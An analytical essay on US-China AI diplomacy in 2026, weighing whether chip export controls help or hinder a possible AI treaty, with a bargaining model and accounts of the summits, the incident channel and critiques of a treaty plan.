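VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, thinks China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to stop it. By that logic, Washington should widen its lead before negotiating.

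The controls also keep most chip production in a few plants outside China. If Chinese chipmakers could freely buy the best lithography machines, they might eventually match TSMC in size, and treaty monitors would have to cover their plants too.

Finally, the United States can offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese concessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security can do this by regulation, as it did for the H200 in January. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists conditional relief from export controls among steps that could be worthwhile. China might declare one civilian data centre, let American inspectors check its chips and receive licences to expand that site. If the inspections went well, the two governments could add another.

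A trade of chips for inspections would be hard to undo, because delivered chips stay in China and inspectors keep what they learned. Access to rented chips in third countries would be easier to withdraw, because a data centre can cut off a tenant whose licence has ended. Washington has been able to offer such licences since November.

### The case that they hinder

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. In June the Commerce Ministry complained of "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the remote access rule economic coercion and accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

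Beijing's statements about the export controls are weak evidence of how the controls affect its view of an AI treaty, because it would probably say the same things either way. But a treaty would require Chinese officials to accept limits that closely resemble the ones they have opposed since 2022. For example, MIRI's draft measures chips with the formula from the American export rules.

The controls may also make Chinese chips harder to count. A Brookings report cited by Fudan University found that the controls could restrict China's computing power in the short term but speed up its efforts to build its own supply chain. Chinese designers already supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. So far the controls have deprived China of far more compute than its own industry has replaced, but a treaty also depends on how many chips have no foreign record. Suppose that without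 controls China would have 10 million chips, including 1 million it made itself. Foreign sellers would have no record of that 1 million. If controls cut the total to 3 million and China made half, the number without a foreign record would rise to 1.5 million.

Smuggled chips are also hard to trace, and nobody would have needed to smuggle them if the sales had been legal.

### What a freeze would lock in

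In Plan A's projections, the United States has 80% of the world's compute just before the deal and China has 8%. A treaty that froze both countries' chips at that point would make that ten-to-one ratio permanent.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had, a much milder limit than Plan A would at first place on China. Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 and left two years later. Plan A would let China catch up to 20% of the world's compute by 2040, against 35% for the United States, which is slightly lower than the ratio Japan rejected.

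Friedman argues that this leaves very little room for a bargain. Washington is most likely to refuse the things that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment enforced by inspectors.

A simple calculation shows when a bargain is possible. Let a deal be worth 100 in total, to be divided between the two countries. In a race, the winner takes the whole 100 unless there is a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe, *a* the chance of winning that Washington gives itself, and *b* the chance that Beijing gives itself. Some division suits both if:

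(1 − c) × (a + b) ≤ 1

Suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and agree that the United States has an 80% chance of winning. To accept a deal, Washington then needs at least 64 out of 100 and Beijing at least 16, which leaves 20 to bargain over. But if Washington thinks its own chance is 85% and Beijing thinks its own is 50%, they need 68 and 40, which add up to more than 100, so no division would satisfy both. With those odds, they could agree only if both thought the risk of catastrophe was at least 26%.

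A large lead doesn't rule out a deal if both sides accept that it exists, although the weaker side would get a small share and might refuse it out of pride. Disagreement about the lead is a bigger obstacle. Trump puts it at one to two years, while Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind. Exchanging chip counts might bring the two governments' estimates closer together, even before they agreed on any limit.

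In Gan's model of a pause, a compute gap gives the leader much longer to respond to cheating, but the agreement ends far sooner if the leader expects to get more than half the control in a race. Export controls that slow cheating could also leave one party with too little to gain from the deal.

### The Beijing summit and the H200s

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, on the first visit by an American president in nine years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was a late addition to the group of business leaders and boarded the presidential plane in Alaska. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said they "didn't come up", but later said they did.

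The two presidents agreed to restart government talks on AI, which had stopped after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The main result of those earlier talks came six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025).

News of the H200 purchases that Washington had cleared came out during the visit. The purchases would have equalled about ten months of Huawei's expected 2026 output, but Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by 25 May. Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own chips.

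Fudan University's analysis, written by three research assistants, says this leaves out the American terms. The 25% payment to the US government would let Washington profit from China's computing infrastructure. The requirement to test the chips in the United States raised fears of tampering, and accepting it would amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain. The analysis also expresses doubt that China will build critical infrastructure on a supply it considers unstable or insecure. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that six months later Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

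This weakens the case for trading chips for inspections. If Beijing balks at a fee and a laboratory test, it seems unlikely to admit American inspectors to its data centres in return for the same chips.

This is limited evidence. The H200 is a second-tier chip, and Beijing may have been holding out for a better one or for easier terms. Chinese companies clearly want American compute, since they rent about a million H100-equivalents of it abroad. Washington also hasn't tried trading chips for limits on AI development, as supporters of the controls have in mind. Its January terms covered revenue, testing and diversion, but included no such limits.

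### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington in late September, and the two governments announced, in almost the same words, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American version refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's new name for AI in general, not the superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban.

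Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. He told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

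The US lead seems to have made Trump comfortable talking to China but unwilling to give anything up, which counts against the argument that a lead produces agreements.

Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 28 September his Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington, but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Camp and Bachman had already identified the UN's role as a point of disagreement in 2025. A treaty run by a two-member council, as in MIRI's draft, would fit neither Trump's position nor China's public position.

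The incident channel is also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country as a likely trigger. Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

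None of this depends on how many chips either country has, so the two governments can easily agree on the channel during a dispute over chips. But for the same reason, running it will give them no practice in counting compute.

### The remote access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent's Treasury had helped direct the rule, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, so the same department was involved in both the new restriction and the AI dialogue.

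China's Commerce Ministry said US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If export controls harm talks on AI, the harm should have been visible in this case.

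The new chip restrictions mostly didn't disrupt Trump's meeting with Xi, who greeted him at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and left out the restrictions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing was emphasizing the broader direction of the relationship. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Chinese officials blame divisions inside the administration for the new curbs, so they have a reason to stay close to Trump and try to stop the "spiral".

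In her explanation, Beijing keeps negotiating partly because of the controls. But it would be negotiating to get them lifted, which doesn't mean it wants limits on AI.

Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called this understanding one of the main achievements of the trip. Global Times (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but no agreement about military decisions, so the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major action.

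On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. Xi sounds much closer to accepting a treaty, but human control is easy to favour, and he has not offered to declare China's chips or admit inspectors.

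### The November dialogue and the Miami meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides then set the next session for 27 November, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first in September. As of early December, neither government had published any limit on compute.

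Beijing is also adding export controls of its own. On 30 November it announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences from 29 December. The controls could give China leverage, as chips do for Washington, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the move as a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July, and does not present it as a response to the chip rule.

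Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), which draws on a South China Morning Post report, lists AI regulation among the expected topics, along with trade and Taiwan. More urgent deadlines could easily crowd out AI. China has suspended its rare-earth export controls and a 24% tariff on American goods only until 10 January 2027, and data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies need American licences by 17 February.

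Because those dates are so close, Washington seems more likely to trade any easing of chip controls for minerals or tariff cuts than for access to Chinese data centres. It could then have less to offer if serious talks on AI limits began later.

The events of 2026 are evidence against the stronger claims on both sides. The two governments reached small agreements on AI even as controls tightened, so controls don't prevent cooperation that requires little of either side. The American lead produced no offer to limit anything, and China showed little interest in the chips it was allowed to buy. Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept inspections in return for a much larger relaxation of the controls.

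### What a treaty would still need

| Treaty element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declared chips and data centres | None |
| Limits on training, capability or chip numbers | None |
| Inspections or monitoring devices | None |
| Relief from export controls in return for compliance | None |
| Rules for disputes, violations and withdrawal | None |
| Shared tests of models | Plans to exchange testing practices |
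| Incident alerts | A channel agreed in principle, with no published threshold |
| Human control of weapons | A 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account of a wider understanding |

Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says frequent summits become valuable when they build enough working arrangements that the presidents don't have to settle every dispute themselves.

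### Obstacles in Washington

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a formal treaty, so it would need support from both parties. Trump could make a less formal agreement on his own authority, but his successor could drop it just as easily, as Trump did with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran.

Congress is moving towards tighter controls. In the spring the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and lawmakers have since agreed to put chip tracking into the annual defence act. A president can relax regulations as part of a deal but needs another vote in Congress to relax a law, so writing more of the controls into law would leave the president with less to offer China.

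The administration is also divided. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Bessent has said he disagrees with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down their differences. Zhu worries that the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy could revive anti-China feeling in Washington. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University is less worried. He told Global Times that Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

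Companies disagree about export controls. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report during the Beijing summit warning that Chinese developers could use loopholes in the controls to come within months of American models. Neither position amounts to support for trading chips for inspections.

### Obstacles in Beijing

China's leaders face fewer legal hurdles, but they would have to concede more to allow inspections. Friedman argues that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and that it may understand the risks of AI and still prefer a weaker system that it controls. An international arrangement would expose sensitive research and constrain the military. It would also limit the Party's freedom to change its mind, and outsiders would have to be able to verify that limit.

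Relief from export controls could also hurt companies that Beijing wants to help. Huawei gains customers partly because the best Nvidia chips are unavailable, and large imports of those chips would reduce its orders just as it tries to expand. Alibaba and ByteDance would welcome the chips, but in the H200 case Beijing put self-reliance ahead of what its internet companies wanted.

The public record shows little of how Chinese officials debate this among themselves. The scholars quoted here mostly stress stability and dialogue, as the government does. Their comments are better evidence of what Beijing will allow people to say in public than of what agreement it would sign.

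### Plan A's political assumptions

Friedman mainly objects that Plan A treats a shared fear as if it were an agreement. He reads the AI Futures Project as expecting Chinese leaders to change their position once they realise what superintelligence would mean. The calculation above partly supports that expectation, since a higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe can make a deal possible between governments that disagree about who would win. But the governments would still have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

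He also thinks the plan credits each country with the other's strengths. China can direct companies and build quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has the auditors and the courts, but its data centres are privately owned, and Congress, judges and state governments can all obstruct government plans. Plan A assumes that Washington suddenly commands its industry and Beijing becomes transparent. The plan also moves from prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years, although by the project's own assessment much of the core technical work is late or hasn't begun.

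Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain too, asking for security guarantees, exemptions or money in return for their cooperation. Friedman objects to the project's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

Much of this criticism is fair, though the project concedes part of it. Friedman reports that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15%. He may also be too sure that a closed state won't accept inspectors. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for decades before it let American inspectors be stationed at the gate of a missile plant. The change required a new leader in Moscow and a rule that applied equally to both sides.

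Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by laws that could survive a change of government. Those steps look much more achievable than Plan A, and the US could offer relief from export controls in exchange for some of them. But he gives no timetable, and the AI Futures Project's default forecast is that superintelligence will arrive around 2030.
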